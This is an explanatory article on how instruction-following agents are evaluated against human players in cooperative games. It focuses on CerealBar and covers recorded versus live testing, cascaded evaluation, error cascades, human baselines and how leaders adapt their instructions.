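# Comparing language-instructed agents with human players in live games

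## Recorded tests, live tests and the human baseline

An instruction-following agent is a computer program that turns requests in ordinary language into actions. Researchers often test such agents in cooperative two-player games, because a game provides a common goal, a score and a log of every move. The leader plans and gives the instructions, and the follower, who can be a person or an agent, carries them out. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) uses these names for the roles in the card game CerealBar, the first worked case here. Papers from the AI company DeepMind call the leader the "setter" and the follower the "solver".

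Suppose a leader asks for two cards, a red one by the lake and a blue one behind the house, and the follower picks up the red card and then a green one. The leader sees the mistake and either asks again in plainer words or gets the blue card without the follower's help. Now suppose a researcher tests an agent by replaying a saved game in which a human follower picked up both cards correctly and the leader then asked for a third card by the tower. If the agent picks up the green card instead of the blue one, it still receives the request for the card by the tower next, even though the blue card is still behind the house.

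Recorded evaluation, also called static evaluation, tests an agent on instructions saved from past games. Live evaluation puts the agent in a real-time game with a person who sees what it does and can respond. Partner adaptation refers to changes the person makes to suit the partner, such as using simpler wording, setting easier tasks or doing more of the work alone. A live result is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers usually compare it with a human baseline, which is the result when a person fills the agent's role under the same conditions. The score gap is the human baseline minus the agent's result on the same measure.

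### Leaders who can react and leaders who cannot

Some notation helps to keep the two tests apart. Let S(f, L) be the expected score when follower f plays with leader L, averaged over many games with their different maps and their luck. L stands for a person's whole way of leading, including how that person reacts to trouble. In live play the instruction at step t depends on everything the leader has seen so far:

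xₜ = L(history of the game with f up to step t)

In a recording it is instead

xₜ = L(history of the game with f₀ up to step t)

where f₀ is the human follower who happened to play that day. The agent under test appears nowhere in the second line. As long as the agent does what f₀ did, the two lines give the same instruction. From its first departure onwards they can differ, and the recorded test no longer estimates S(f, L).

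Suhr and colleagues had this problem in training as well as in testing. A saved game records only what the leader did after a correct execution, so they had no reliable way to score an agent's actions after a wrong one. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team similarly wrote in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) that the setter's saved actions are "unlikely to make sense" once the agent has acted differently.

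Recorded tests are often too hard, because an agent's early mistake can make later instructions difficult or impossible to carry out (an error cascade), and nobody is there to repair the damage. But if a researcher puts the game back into the correct position before each instruction, a mistake doesn't affect later instructions, and the test is too easy. Whether a recorded score is higher or lower than the live one therefore depends a good deal on the protocol.

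Wording is a separate source of error in recorded tests, because instructions saved from games between two people were meant for a person. DeepMind's team observed that people give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which makes a weak agent look better in live play. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar difference in customer service. A language model rated customers' messages to human staff 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar than messages to a chatbot, with no significant difference in how much useful information they held. The messages came from ordinary chat logs without random assignment, so part of the difference may come from which customers talked to staff and which to the chatbot. The practical effect also looks modest, since adding terse and elaborate rewrites to training data from human conversations improved a model's accuracy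 on chatbot users' requests by 2.9% in relative terms.

A leader in a game has more room to adapt than a customer does, since the leader can change the task or do it alone. *CB2* (Sharf, Gul and Artzi, 2023), which describes a rebuilt version of CerealBar, calls the result a "constant distribution shift": the instructions and situations an agent meets keep moving away from the ones it trained on. If the agent also learns between games, both partners are changing, which *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes as a feedback loop. This makes it hard to tell which partner caused an improvement in score.

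### The partner-swap comparison

One way to measure the gap between an agent and a person in the follower's role is the general method in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), which was written with robots and software agents in mind. An evaluator draws a random task d and a team B that can reach some minimum score on it, removes one team member at random, and puts each of two candidates in the empty place in turn. The evaluator repeats this many times, adds up the scores s(B, d) that the team gets with each candidate, and prefers the candidate with the higher total.

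In a two-player instruction game the empty place is always the follower's, and S(f, L) is the average of s({f, L}, d) over tasks. The candidates are a human follower and the agent, so the quantity of interest is

score gap = average over leaders of [S(human, L) − S(agent, L)]

Stone and colleagues have both candidates play the same task with the same teammates. This is easy when the teammates are programs that can be reset, but a person who has just played a map remembers where the cards were. Live studies therefore draw leaders from one pool, randomly assign each game a human or agent follower, hide which it is, and compare the mean scores.

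The single pool matters because leaders differ a lot in skill. Sharf and colleagues regard the leader's role as significantly more critical to a good game than the follower's, and give it to the better performers. Suppose strong leaders score 12 with a human follower and 8 with the agent, while weak leaders score 6 and 2. The gap is 4 points for both. If strong leaders play three quarters of the human followers' games but only one quarter of the agent's, the means are 10.5 and 3.5, and the gap appears to be 7 even though the agent hasn't changed.

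A common pool does not prevent this by itself, because leaders might choose their partners, or the human games might all take place in the first week, before anyone has had much practice. Random assignment removes both problems on average, and running the two kinds of game over the same period, as Suhr and colleagues did, guards against changes in the pool over time. The same reasoning applies outside games. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) splits the result of joint work into a part due to the user and a part due to the AI model. Each user works with only one model, so the comparison between models depends on the random assignment of users to models.

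Hiding the follower's identity matters because the label alone changes how people behave. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), people played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Every partner was a simple program, but some participants believed theirs was human. In the first of two experiments, with 2,053 participants, the odds of cooperating were about a third as high when people thought they faced a bot. Those people also had about half the odds of cooperating later, when they were given a new partner who really was human.

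The size of these effects should not transfer to CerealBar-like games, where leader and follower share one score and neither gains by betrayal, but the direction might. A leader who expects little from a bot could stop delegating before the follower has done anything wrong. Carry-over between games is also a reason to randomise their order if the same leaders play with both kinds of follower.

Suhr and colleagues told leaders that the follower would be a human or a program, without saying which in a given game. Sharf and colleagues did much the same, and found that leaders could infer the answer fairly consistently. This does limited harm, because a suspicion that arises from how the follower plays is an effect of the follower and belongs in S(f, L), whereas the effect of an announcement before the first move does not. However, leaders who know that a bot is possible may treat some human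 followers with suspicion, which would put the human baseline slightly below what two people achieve when neither doubts that the other is human.

Finally, the human and the agent must play under the same conditions, with the same view of the map, time limits, channels of communication and incentives for the leader. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports less cooperation between people and a robot than between people, but the two studies being compared differed in whether players could see that the partner was a robot, whether they could speak, and what strategy the partner used. Finding out which difference was responsible required another study, with the AI disguised as a human.

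Published human baselines often leave out such details. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) asks researchers to give humans and machines matching trials, and to report how many people took part, how expert they were and how much they varied. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. A baseline is hard to use without its conditions, because "human performance" could mean that of a hurried beginner or an expert with plenty of time.

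Means are the right thing to compare because single games vary so much. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and each kind of follower plays 25 games, the 95% interval around the gap is roughly 2.2 points either way. With 100 games each, it shrinks to about 1.1. These intervals are too narrow when a few leaders play many of the games, because games with the same leader resemble each other. Even a precise estimate of the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from misunderstood instructions, slow play or the leader's caution, which is a separate problem.

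### Cost, control and realism

Recorded tests avoid much of this trouble. Once the games have been saved, a new agent can go through them overnight, at little cost if a program can do the scoring. Every agent gets exactly the same instructions, so a difference in scores can't be due to one agent having better leaders. A researcher can also rerun the test after changing one component of an agent, or return to it years later. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) similarly describes fixed benchmarks for language models as standardised, repeatable and easy to compare across models. The drawback is that the conditions are fixed too. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in dialogue research, where static evaluation saves time and labour but gives a biased picture of how a system would do in use. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) points out that coding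 agents tested offline have no user to interact with.

Live evaluation measures what developers of these agents want, which is success with a person who reacts. DeepMind's team called it a "gold standard" and then listed its faults at length. Each of their agents played an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes, or some 183 hours of human play, for around 7,700 instructions. DeepMind's earlier paper *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) points out that this process can't be sped up, because each person can play with only one agent at a time and the game has to run in real time. Scores varied between participants, and for the same participant from one session to the next. Nobody could predict what people would ask for, so it was also hard to say why one agent had done better than another.

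A team that wants to compare fifty versions of an agent usually can't test each one live, but recordings alone can't show that an agent works well with people. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that standalone and team evaluations answer different questions, and propose using them in sequence. Cheap standalone benchmarks screen for basic ability, stand-ins for human partners support quick rounds of design, and tests with real participants come last, for systems close to deployment. That seems sensible, provided that the earlier stages rank agents in roughly the same order as tests with real partners would, which has to be checked for each game and each kind of agent.

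### Instructions, games and opinions

Reports on these agents use "performance" for several measures, and an agent can improve on one without improving on the others. Success per instruction is the share of instructions the follower carries out correctly. Score per game is what the pair achieves, such as the number of card sets they complete. The partner's opinion is what the leader says about the follower after the game.

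Success per instruction is easiest to measure on a recording, where a program can compare the agent's final position and cards with those of the original follower. Live play has no reference for comparison, because nobody has demonstrated the right response to an instruction the leader has just typed. Suhr and Artzi paid workers to watch and judge a sample of the executions, and counted any instruction that the leader had cut short as a failure. They tracked game scores and users' ratings separately.

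The first two quantities are only loosely related, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a set needs three instructions and the follower gets each one right 80% of the time. With no chance of repair, the pair completes the set about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the leader notices each failure and can ask once more, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the set about 88%, even though the follower understands language no better. The extra requests use up turns, so some of the gain is lost over a whole game. A leader who asks for tiny, easy steps can also raise success per instruction while lowering the score per game.

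The partner's opinion can differ from both. Two pairs may finish with equal scores even though one leader delegated half the work and the other, after a few bad experiences, fetched nearly every card alone. Collaboration quality covers effort, division of labour, the repair of errors, and whether the person would willingly play with that partner again. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, built a framework that separates the process from the final output, the user's own view from an outside judge's, and preference from quality. They tried it on four language models in five tasks, including crosswords and text summarisation. The model that did worst without a user could do as well as the others, or better, when a person worked with it.

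## CerealBar: testing a follower on recorded games

On recorded games, the follower that Suhr and colleagues built for CerealBar in 2019 handled the cards correctly for more than half of the instructions but scored less than one point per game. Much of the difference comes from the game's rules.

Two players walk around a randomly generated map and collect cards. A valid set is three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number of shapes, such as one red square, two blue hearts and three green stars. Either player selects a card by stepping on it and deselects it by stepping on it again. The pair scores a point when the only selected cards on the map form a valid set. Those cards then disappear and three new ones appear in random places.

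The leader sees the whole map from above but can take only five steps per turn. The follower can take ten but sees only what is straight ahead, in first person. The leader therefore has a reason to delegate, especially when a card is far away. Only the leader can send messages, so a confused follower can't ask what an instruction means.

Instructions go into a queue. The follower sees the current instruction and the earlier ones, and must mark the current one as done before the next appears. A leader can therefore write two instructions in one turn, one to finish a set and another to walk towards the next. This saves time, but if the follower makes a mistake on the first, it will start the second from the wrong place before the leader can react. In the later version of the game by Sharf and colleagues, the leader can cancel the current instruction and everything queued behind it.

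### The recorded games

Suhr and colleagues recruited 264 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 1,526 games between human leaders and human followers. They kept 1,202 games, which contained 23,979 instructions, and used 960 for training, 120 for development (comparing versions of the agent) and 122 for the final test. Training games averaged 20 instructions, 7.9 points and about sixteen and a half minutes.

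In the discarded games, the follower completed no instructions or acted in ways that didn't seem to match them. Discarding them makes sense for training, since an agent shouldn't learn to imitate a follower who didn't follow instructions. But it also removes many of the games in which communication went worst, so the remaining recordings mostly show leaders working with competent followers.

These followers also became more competent over time. *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following* (Effenberger, Yan and colleagues, 2021) puts 795 of the training games in chronological order and compares the first tenth with the last. The mean score rose from 3.8 to 12.3. Instructions grew from 11.9 to 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and leaders increasingly asked for several cards at once. Followers wasted 2.4 steps per instruction instead of 3.7, even though the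 routes had become longer. Leaders therefore wrote many of the recorded instructions for practised followers.

### The 2019 follower

The agent, now outdated, was a small neural network trained only on the CerealBar games, without a pretrained language model. Its first stage took an instruction and the map and produced four sets of probabilities over positions: where to walk, which cards to select, which cards to avoid, and which positions were impassable. The second stage used the part of this plan around the agent to choose one move at a time.

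Unlike the human followers, the agent had access to the whole map and never had to turn around to look for a card, so any comparison with them somewhat favors the agent. Sharf and colleagues dropped the assumption of full map access in their later agent.

The recorded human games rarely show what to do after a mistake, so training on them did little to teach the agent to recover. Suhr and colleagues give the example of a follower who should go to the left of a tree and then get the card straight ahead. If the agent stops in the wrong place, the card may no longer be straight ahead. To teach recovery, they ran the agent on each training instruction and checked where it ended up. If it had the right cards but the wrong position or direction, they created a new example of the next instruction, starting from the agent's actual position and taking the shortest path to the right card. They called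 this method example aggregation. They also trained the network to tell ordinary examples apart from recovery examples that started far from the original position.

The method didn't cover how a follower might respond after picking up the wrong card, such as by deselecting it or by stopping to wait for the leader to correct the mistake. Suhr and colleagues left that problem for future work.

### Why a full replay breaks down

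The most obvious way to test an agent on recorded games is to start at the beginning of a game and have the agent carry out every instruction in order, while a program repeats the leader's original moves. With the best model, earlier errors made 82% of the instructions in the development set impossible to carry out.

The game's rules make these cascading errors severe. If the agent misses one card, the pair doesn't complete the set, so the three new cards never appear, even though the recorded leader will soon ask for them. If the agent picks up an extra card, that card stays selected and blocks every later set until a player steps on it again, which the recorded leader has no reason to do.

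A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the agent leaves the cards in the correct state on 58% of instructions, its errors are independent, and a game has 20 instructions. On average, it then gets through about 1.4 instructions before its first card error, and about 88% of the instructions come after that error. Not every error ruins everything that follows, so the observed 82% is about what one would expect. A full replay therefore mostly tests the first few instructions of each game, and nearly all of the expensive data after that is wasted.

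Restoring the correct position before every instruction uses all the data but hides how an agent's mistakes affect later instructions. Two agents can get the same score under both protocols even though one is better at recovering from mistakes.

### Cascaded evaluation

As a compromise, Suhr and colleagues proposed cascaded evaluation, which restores the correct position once, at a chosen instruction, and then lets the agent continue to the end of the game without further help. The evaluation repeats this from every starting instruction.

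For a game with three instructions, the procedure is:

1. Start at the beginning and run instructions (1,2,3).
2. Restore the position that the human players had reached before instruction 2, and run (2,3).
3. Restore the position before instruction 3, and run (3).

For each run, the evaluator calculates the share of the remaining instructions that the agent carried out correctly, and then averages over the runs. If a game has n instructions and the agent succeeds on cⱼ of them when it starts at instruction j, the average for that game is

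cascaded score = (1/n) × Σⱼ cⱼ / (n − j + 1)

The same method works for points. The evaluator leaves out points that the human pair scored before the restart and calculates what share of the remaining points the agent scored.

Suhr and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two hypothetical models, A and B. Both can carry out instruction 3 from the correct position, and both fail on instructions 1 and 2. But B can recover from its failure on instruction 2 and still carry out instruction 3, while A can't. Suppose also that a failure on instruction 1 makes the rest of the game impossible for both. The scores are then:

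| Protocol | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction from the correct position | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Complete game, all instructions required | 0 | 0 |
| Cascaded: (1,2,3) | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Cascaded: (2,3) | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| Cascaded: (3) | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Cascaded average | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Only the cascaded average separates the models, and the whole difference comes from the run that starts at instruction 2.

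The average gives later instructions more weight, though. The last instruction appears in every run, including one where it is the only instruction, while the first appears only in the longest run. In the three-instruction example, instruction 3 carries 61% of the weight and instruction 1 carries 11%. With 20 instructions, the last carries about 18% and the first 0.25%. Cascaded evaluation uses all the data, but its score depends heavily on how the agent does near the end of each game, after human players have left the game in a good state.

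### Results on the test games

Suhr and colleagues compared their model with a simpler network that went from words to actions without the intermediate plan. They also replayed the human followers' original actions as a ceiling. On the 122 test games the results were:

| Measure | Simpler network | Full model | Replayed human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct card state, per instruction | 37.3% | 58.4% | 99.7% |
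| Correct cards and final position, per instruction | 10.8% | 32.1% | 99.7% |
| Remaining instructions followed, cascaded | 8.7% | 15.4% | 96.8% |
| Possible points scored, cascaded | 6.5% | 17.9% | 95.6% |
| Points per full game | 0.22 | 0.62 | 6.66 |

On about a quarter of the instructions, the agent got the cards right but stopped in the wrong place, which accounts for the drop from 58.4% to 32.1%. This error doesn't lower the card score in a test that resets the game before each instruction. In a sequence, the agent starts the next instruction from the wrong place, where "turn left" or "straight ahead" may mean something different. Example aggregation was supposed to help with this type of error.

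The agent scored about 9% of what the replayed human actions achieved in full games, but 17.9% of the possible points in cascaded evaluation. Restarts probably explain most of the difference. When a run begins halfway through a set, the human players may have already selected two of its cards, so the agent needs only one more to score the point. The cascaded figure is useful for comparing agents that get the same head starts, but it doesn't measure the share of a human pair's score that the agent would get by itself.

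Neither figure predicts a live score. In live games, the same model averaged 6.2 points with human leaders, who could react to it. Each completed set in those games also earned extra turns.

Replayed human actions don't get 100% because the test always allows the follower ten steps per turn, while in some original games the follower's turn ended before all ten were used. The replayed follower can then run ahead of the recorded leader, which changes the order of their moves. Suppose the leader is about to collect the last card of a set, and the follower uses its spare steps to reach a card for the next set. When the leader arrives, four cards are selected instead of three, and the pair gets no point.

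This lowers the score of a full game more than the cascaded 95.6% suggests. The training games averaged 7.9 points, and Suhr and colleagues split the data into three parts with roughly equal mean scores. A replay that reaches 6.66 has therefore probably lost more than a point per game to timing alone. An agent's recorded score also includes this kind of loss, even when the agent understands every instruction.

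### How the measure changes the design

Suhr and colleagues used the cascaded share of points as their main measure, and it sometimes favoured different designs from the simpler measures. They removed parts of the agent one at a time and trained each version three times. The development results below show the mean and the standard deviation over those three runs:

| Version | Correct card state | Points per full game | Possible points scored, cascaded |
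|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 58.2% ± 0.5 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Without example aggregation | 59.4% ± 1.8 | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 16.5% ± 0.4 |
| Without recovery classifier | 57.5% ± 2.1 | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 16.7% ± 0.6 |
| Without joint fine-tuning | 43.6% ± 1.9 | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 9.2% ± 0.9 |

Removing example aggregation raises card accuracy from 58.2% to 59.4% but lowers the share of points from 18.1% to 16.5%. A developer who looked only at card accuracy would therefore remove it. The drop in points fits the purpose of the method, which is to help the agent continue after an error. Card accuracy can't measure that ability because the test resets the game after every instruction.

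The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. The rise in card accuracy is well within the variation between runs. The fall in points is larger relative to that variation, but each version was run only three times, and the cascaded share of *instructions* followed hardly changed (20.5% against 20.4%). These results suggest that example aggregation has no benefit for card accuracy and a probable benefit for the share of points.

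The last row is a much stronger argument against full-game scores. Joint fine-tuning trains the two stages together after each has learned separately. Without it, the cascaded share of points falls by half and card accuracy falls by almost 15 percentage points, yet the full-game score barely changes. Both versions fail so early in most games that their scores are close to zero, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

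Recorded tests also help locate a weakness. When Suhr and colleagues gave the second stage a perfect plan instead of the agent's own, card accuracy rose to 87.4%. Most of the card errors therefore came from turning the instruction into a plan rather than from following it.

Suhr and colleagues used only the version with the highest cascaded score in their live games with people. It is therefore unknown whether that version would also be the best partner, or whether an extra 1.6 percentage points on recordings would produce any extra points in live play.

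### A leader who never reacts

Language-model agents are far more capable than the 2019 follower, but evaluators still have to decide what happens after an error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested small and medium-sized models on chains of tool calls, where each call could depend on the previous result. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57% of the calls right when given a correct history and 18% when continuing from its own history.

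Noorain and colleagues then found that their scoring rule could not detect recovery. It compared every call with a fixed reference answer, but after an error the model could not work out the reference value. None of 580 calls after an error returned to the reference path, but even a model that noticed its mistakes would have got the same result. When they instead scored each call on whether it correctly continued from the value the model actually had, the two weakest models lost only about 15% and 32% of their normal accuracy after an error. The study used artificial tasks and the uncertainty is wide, but the problem with the scoring rule doesn't depend on the sample.

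CerealBar is a milder case, because a follower in the wrong place can often see the right card and walk to it. But if an earlier set was not completed, so the new cards never appeared, a sensible response to the next instruction may not match the recording at all.

Another approach is to choose and order tasks so that correct work on one never invalidates a later one. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Reset*, giving agents up to 20 tasks in a row in a simulated smartphone environment and leaving their errors in place. Across these tasks and a set of programming tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average than when it started each task afresh, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points. Part of the loss may come from the long conversation history rather than from earlier mistakes. This ordering would be hard to achieve in CerealBar, where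 completing one set determines which cards are available for the next.

Cascaded evaluation can show whether an agent recovers by itself, but not whether it recovers well with a leader who reacts. If the agent picks up a wrong card, stopping to wait for a correction could be the best choice in a live game. In a recorded game the correction never comes, so waiting looks like failure. Deselecting the card immediately looks better on a recording, but if a live leader has already planned to step on the same card, the leader's step selects it again.

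## CerealBar: the same follower with live human leaders

In live games of CerealBar, pairs averaged 6.2 points when a person led the 2019 agent and 12.7 when a person led another person. Suhr and colleagues ran 109 games with the agent and 105 with human followers over the same period. The leaders, who were Mechanical Turk workers, did not know which kind of follower they had. The best game with the agent reached 14 points, and the best with a human follower reached 20.

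The score gap of 6.5 points is far too large to be due to chance. Suhr and colleagues give no standard deviations for the live games, but if single games varied by 5 points, the 95% interval would be about 1.3 points either side of the gap. Repeated games by the same leaders would widen the interval, but hardly enough to include zero. Suhr and colleagues also don't report how many different people led, whether each leader played with both kinds of follower, or whether the server assigned followers at random.

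### Why 6.2 and 0.62 are different measurements

In a full replay of recorded games, the same agent averaged 0.62 points, a tenth of its score with live leaders. The recorded leader's moves were fixed in advance, while a live leader can plan around the agent's mistakes.

For example, if the agent steps on a card that the live leader didn't ask for, the leader's screen outlines the invalid selection in red. The leader can then walk to the card and deselect it, or ask the agent to do so, and the pair continues after losing a turn or two.

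A live leader can also collect cards that the agent missed, so part of the 6.2 points is due to the leader. Suhr and colleagues did not measure how many points one partner scores alone. For the rebuilt version of the game, Sharf and colleagues estimate that one player could complete one or two sets alone if the cards were close together, and consider a higher score extremely unlikely. Solo play is also slow under the 2019 rules. If the leader sends no instruction, the game skips the follower's turn but still counts it as used, so the pair has five steps per round instead of fifteen. Most of the 6.2 points therefore probably required the agent's help.

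The instructions and the players changed too. Live leaders wrote shorter instructions for the agent than those in the recordings, and they earned extra turns for each set. The two kinds of score differ widely even for human followers, whose replayed actions reached 6.66 points on the test recordings, compared with 12.7 for human followers in live play. The agent's share of the human result rises from 9% in replay to 49% in live play, but this rise reflects easier instructions, longer games and a different mix of players as well as how much leaders helped by adapting.

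Isolating the effect of the leader's reactions would take another experiment. The same leaders could play on similar maps with a fixed number of turns, and the screen could hide the follower's actions in half of the games. The difference in results between the two halves would show how much it helps to see the follower and respond.

### How leaders changed their instructions

Leaders wrote an average of 8.5 tokens per instruction to the agent and 12.3 to human followers. For scale, "turn around and get the two blue hearts" has 8 tokens, and "get the two blue hearts behind you, then wait by the lake" has 13.

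Effenberger and colleagues found that experienced leaders in human pairs used about 10.7 tokens for each card that either player selected or deselected. At 8.5 tokens, the average instruction to the agent therefore had room for about one card. Giving an unreliable follower one task at a time is sensible, because a mistake on the first of two tasks often spoils the second.

Sending one instruction at a time also wastes moves, because the follower's turn ends when it has completed everything in the queue, even if it has steps left. If the only instruction takes four steps, the other six go unused. The leader could queue a second instruction to use them, but in the 2019 game the leader could not withdraw it if the agent got the first one wrong. Some of the lost points may therefore come from turns in which the agent did exactly what the leader asked, but the leader had started asking for less.

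Leaders also used a smaller vocabulary with the agent, 578 different words against 1,037. This change looks bigger than the one in instruction length, but it is weaker evidence of simplification because the number of different words in a text grows with its length, very roughly with the square root. If the games with the agent had half as many instructions as those with humans, at 8.5 tokens each instead of 12.3, they would contain about 36% as much text. The square-root rule would then predict about 620 different words without any simplification. Suhr and colleagues don't report how many instructions the live games contained, so the true figure could be quite different. Comparing samples of equal length would show whether leaders simplified their vocabulary.

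Leaders can also adapt by choosing what to delegate. Suhr and colleagues expected that a leader might keep short tasks that were hard to describe and give the follower long ones that were easy to describe. They report no figures on this for the live games. The shorter instructions are consistent with leaders doing more of the work themselves, but don't show that they did. Suhr, Yan and colleagues released the recorded games between people and the agent in the project's code repository, *Cereal Bar*, so anyone could count how many cards each partner collected.

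### The leader who noticed that the agent could see everything

At least one leader discovered that the agent, unlike a human follower, had access to the location of every card. This leader just named the card instead of giving directions to it.

That was good play, and a test on recorded games would not have shown it, because the leaders in those games wrote for human followers who needed the directions. But the agent's wider view also raised its score, so the gap would probably have been larger than 6.5 with equal views.

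The trick also makes the figures on language harder to interpret. A leader might write a short instruction because the agent gets confused by long ones, or because the agent doesn't need to be told where to look. Suhr and colleagues don't say how many leaders used the trick. It can't explain short instructions in general, though, because Sharf and colleagues gave their later agent only a partial view and leaders still wrote less to it than to people.

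### Errors and frustration

Leaders reported that the agent got stuck behind objects, selected cards they hadn't mentioned, went in the wrong direction and ignored instructions. If the agent ignores an instruction, the leader can repeat it and loses about a turn. If it walks the wrong way, it also has to walk back. Selecting an extra card is worse, because a player may have to cross half the map to deselect it. Suhr and colleagues took these errors from written comments and did not count them, so it isn't known which type lost the most points.

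In the same comments, leaders wrote that they could easily tell the agent from a human and that working with it was frustrating, so hiding the follower's identity probably worked only for the opening moves. There were no ratings, and the paper doesn't report how many leaders complained.

Part of the frustration may have been about money. *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation* (Suhr, Vania and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers in the original human games received a small base payment plus a bonus for each point, with later points worth more. If the live test used the same scheme, a leader with the agent earned less than half the usual bonus, although the game was probably shorter too. Someone paid by the point has reason to resent a weak partner, and perhaps to work harder than an ordinary user would to rescue the game.

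### How extra turns widen the gap

Each player starts with six turns. Each completed set adds more turns, but the number added shrinks with each set and eventually reaches zero, and no game can exceed 65 turns. The game ends if a pair scores nothing in the first six turns. Suhr and colleagues chose this system to get more data from games that were going well and to let successful players earn more.

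The rule is less suitable for comparing followers. A better follower scores more often per turn and also gets more turns, so the final score counts the same advantage twice.

The paper doesn't say how many turns each set adds, so the schedule in this example is invented. A round is one leader turn plus one follower turn. A game starts with six rounds. Each of the first four sets adds three rounds, each of the next four adds two, each of the next four adds one, and later sets add none. The longest possible game is therefore 30 rounds. To remove luck, the example assumes that a given pair needs the same number of rounds to complete every set.

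| Rounds needed per set | Points if every game lasted 30 rounds | Points with the invented bonus schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |

The pair that needs four rounds per set completes its third set at the end of round 12, which extends its game to 15 rounds. The fourth set would take until round 16, so the game ends at 3 points. The pair that needs three rounds per set keeps finishing sets in time for much longer and reaches 8 points. The slower pair completes only 25% fewer sets per round (0.25 against 0.33), but it finishes with about 62% fewer points.

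Early mistakes also lose more points than late ones. If the three-round pair wastes three rounds before its first set, perhaps because the follower picked up a wrong card, it finishes with 5 points instead of 8. In a game fixed at 30 rounds, the same delay would lose it one point. Under the bonus schedule, it also loses one point if the delay comes after the seventh set. An agent that confuses its leader at the start, before the leader has learned what to avoid, can therefore greatly lower the pair's score.

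The effect disappears once both pairs reach the maximum length, because the faster pair then scores more only in proportion to its speed. In the real data, 454 of the 960 training games reached the limit of 65 turns. The rule therefore exaggerates differences between weak, middling and strong pairs, but not differences among the strongest.

So although the agent's mean was 49% of the human mean, the agent was probably more than half as useful as a human per turn. Points per turn would measure this better, and it should be possible to calculate them from the released recordings. That measure would still be imperfect, because a weak pair plays only the early part of a game, when the leader is still learning what the follower can do.

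### The human baseline rose during data collection

Human pairs had not always scored as high as 12.7 points. Effenberger and colleagues found that human pairs' scores rose from 3.8 to 12.3 over the training games, with no AI involved. That rise is larger than the gap between the agent and the human followers in the live test.

The extra turns must have made this rise larger too, but play clearly improved. Deselections, which usually correct a mistake, fell from 7.9% to 4.5% of card actions. Followers also left fewer instructions unfinished at the end of their turns.

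As leaders' instructions grew longer, the number of instructions per card action fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Leaders put more tasks into single instructions, joining them with phrases like "once you have that card, turn around and". The share of instructions with a conjunction rose from 5.0% to 7.1%. Effenberger and colleagues also considered whether leaders had learned to plan further ahead by queuing more instructions, but the queue at the start of the follower's turn was about as long as before.

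Some of the rise in scores comes from removing beginners from the sample rather than from learning. After the first 367 training games, the organisers split the players into a junior and a senior group. Effenberger and colleagues left out the junior games from then on, so that they could follow the language of a settled community without interference from newcomers. The first four tenths therefore include everybody, while the later ones include only players who had performed well before the split or had since earned promotion.

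The players who did improve seem to have needed dozens of games rather than months of practice. Data collection ran from late January to mid-April 2019 with a pause of about ten weeks, and the last 40% of the games took place within a day and a half. About 40 people played in each tenth of the games, averaging four games each. Someone who played throughout at that rate would have played about 40 games.

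### When practice makes instructions shorter

In many other experiments, people who repeatedly work together use fewer words over time. The standard example is the reference game, in which one player describes an item and the other picks it out from a group. When the same odd shape keeps coming up, the players shorten their long description of it to a nickname.

Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, found the same in assembly tasks. In an online study with 49 pairs, an instructor looked at a picture of two block towers and typed directions, and a builder placed the blocks on an empty grid. Over twelve trials, the pictures showed varying combinations of the same three towers. The match between the finished scene and the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.88 in the first round of trials to 0.98 in the fourth, while the instructions became much shorter.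 Instructors described the position of each block at first and later used names such as "long C" for a whole tower. References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1.

In a second study, 20 pairs used real Lego blocks, and the builder wore an augmented-reality headset that showed the instructor's hand movements and played their recorded voice. The success rate rose from 74% to 98% as the messages became shorter. In the first round, instructors tended to explain the blocks first and mention the tower's new name near the end. In later rounds, they began with the name. In the first round, 19 of the 20 builders placed the blocks one by one, but by the fourth, 11 were assembling the whole tower before putting it on the grid.

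Differences between the tasks explain most of the contrast between CerealBar and the assembly studies. In the assembly studies, the amount of work per trial was fixed, so once a pair understood each other, they could save effort only by using fewer words. The same towers also recurred, which made it useful to invent names for them. CerealBar generates a new map for every game and shows ordinary objects, like trees and houses, that already have names. It also lets the leader ask for any number of things at once. CerealBar leaders delegated more as their partners became more skilled, and the number of tokens per card action was slightly higher at the end (10.7) than at the beginning (9.9), after a peak of 11.8.

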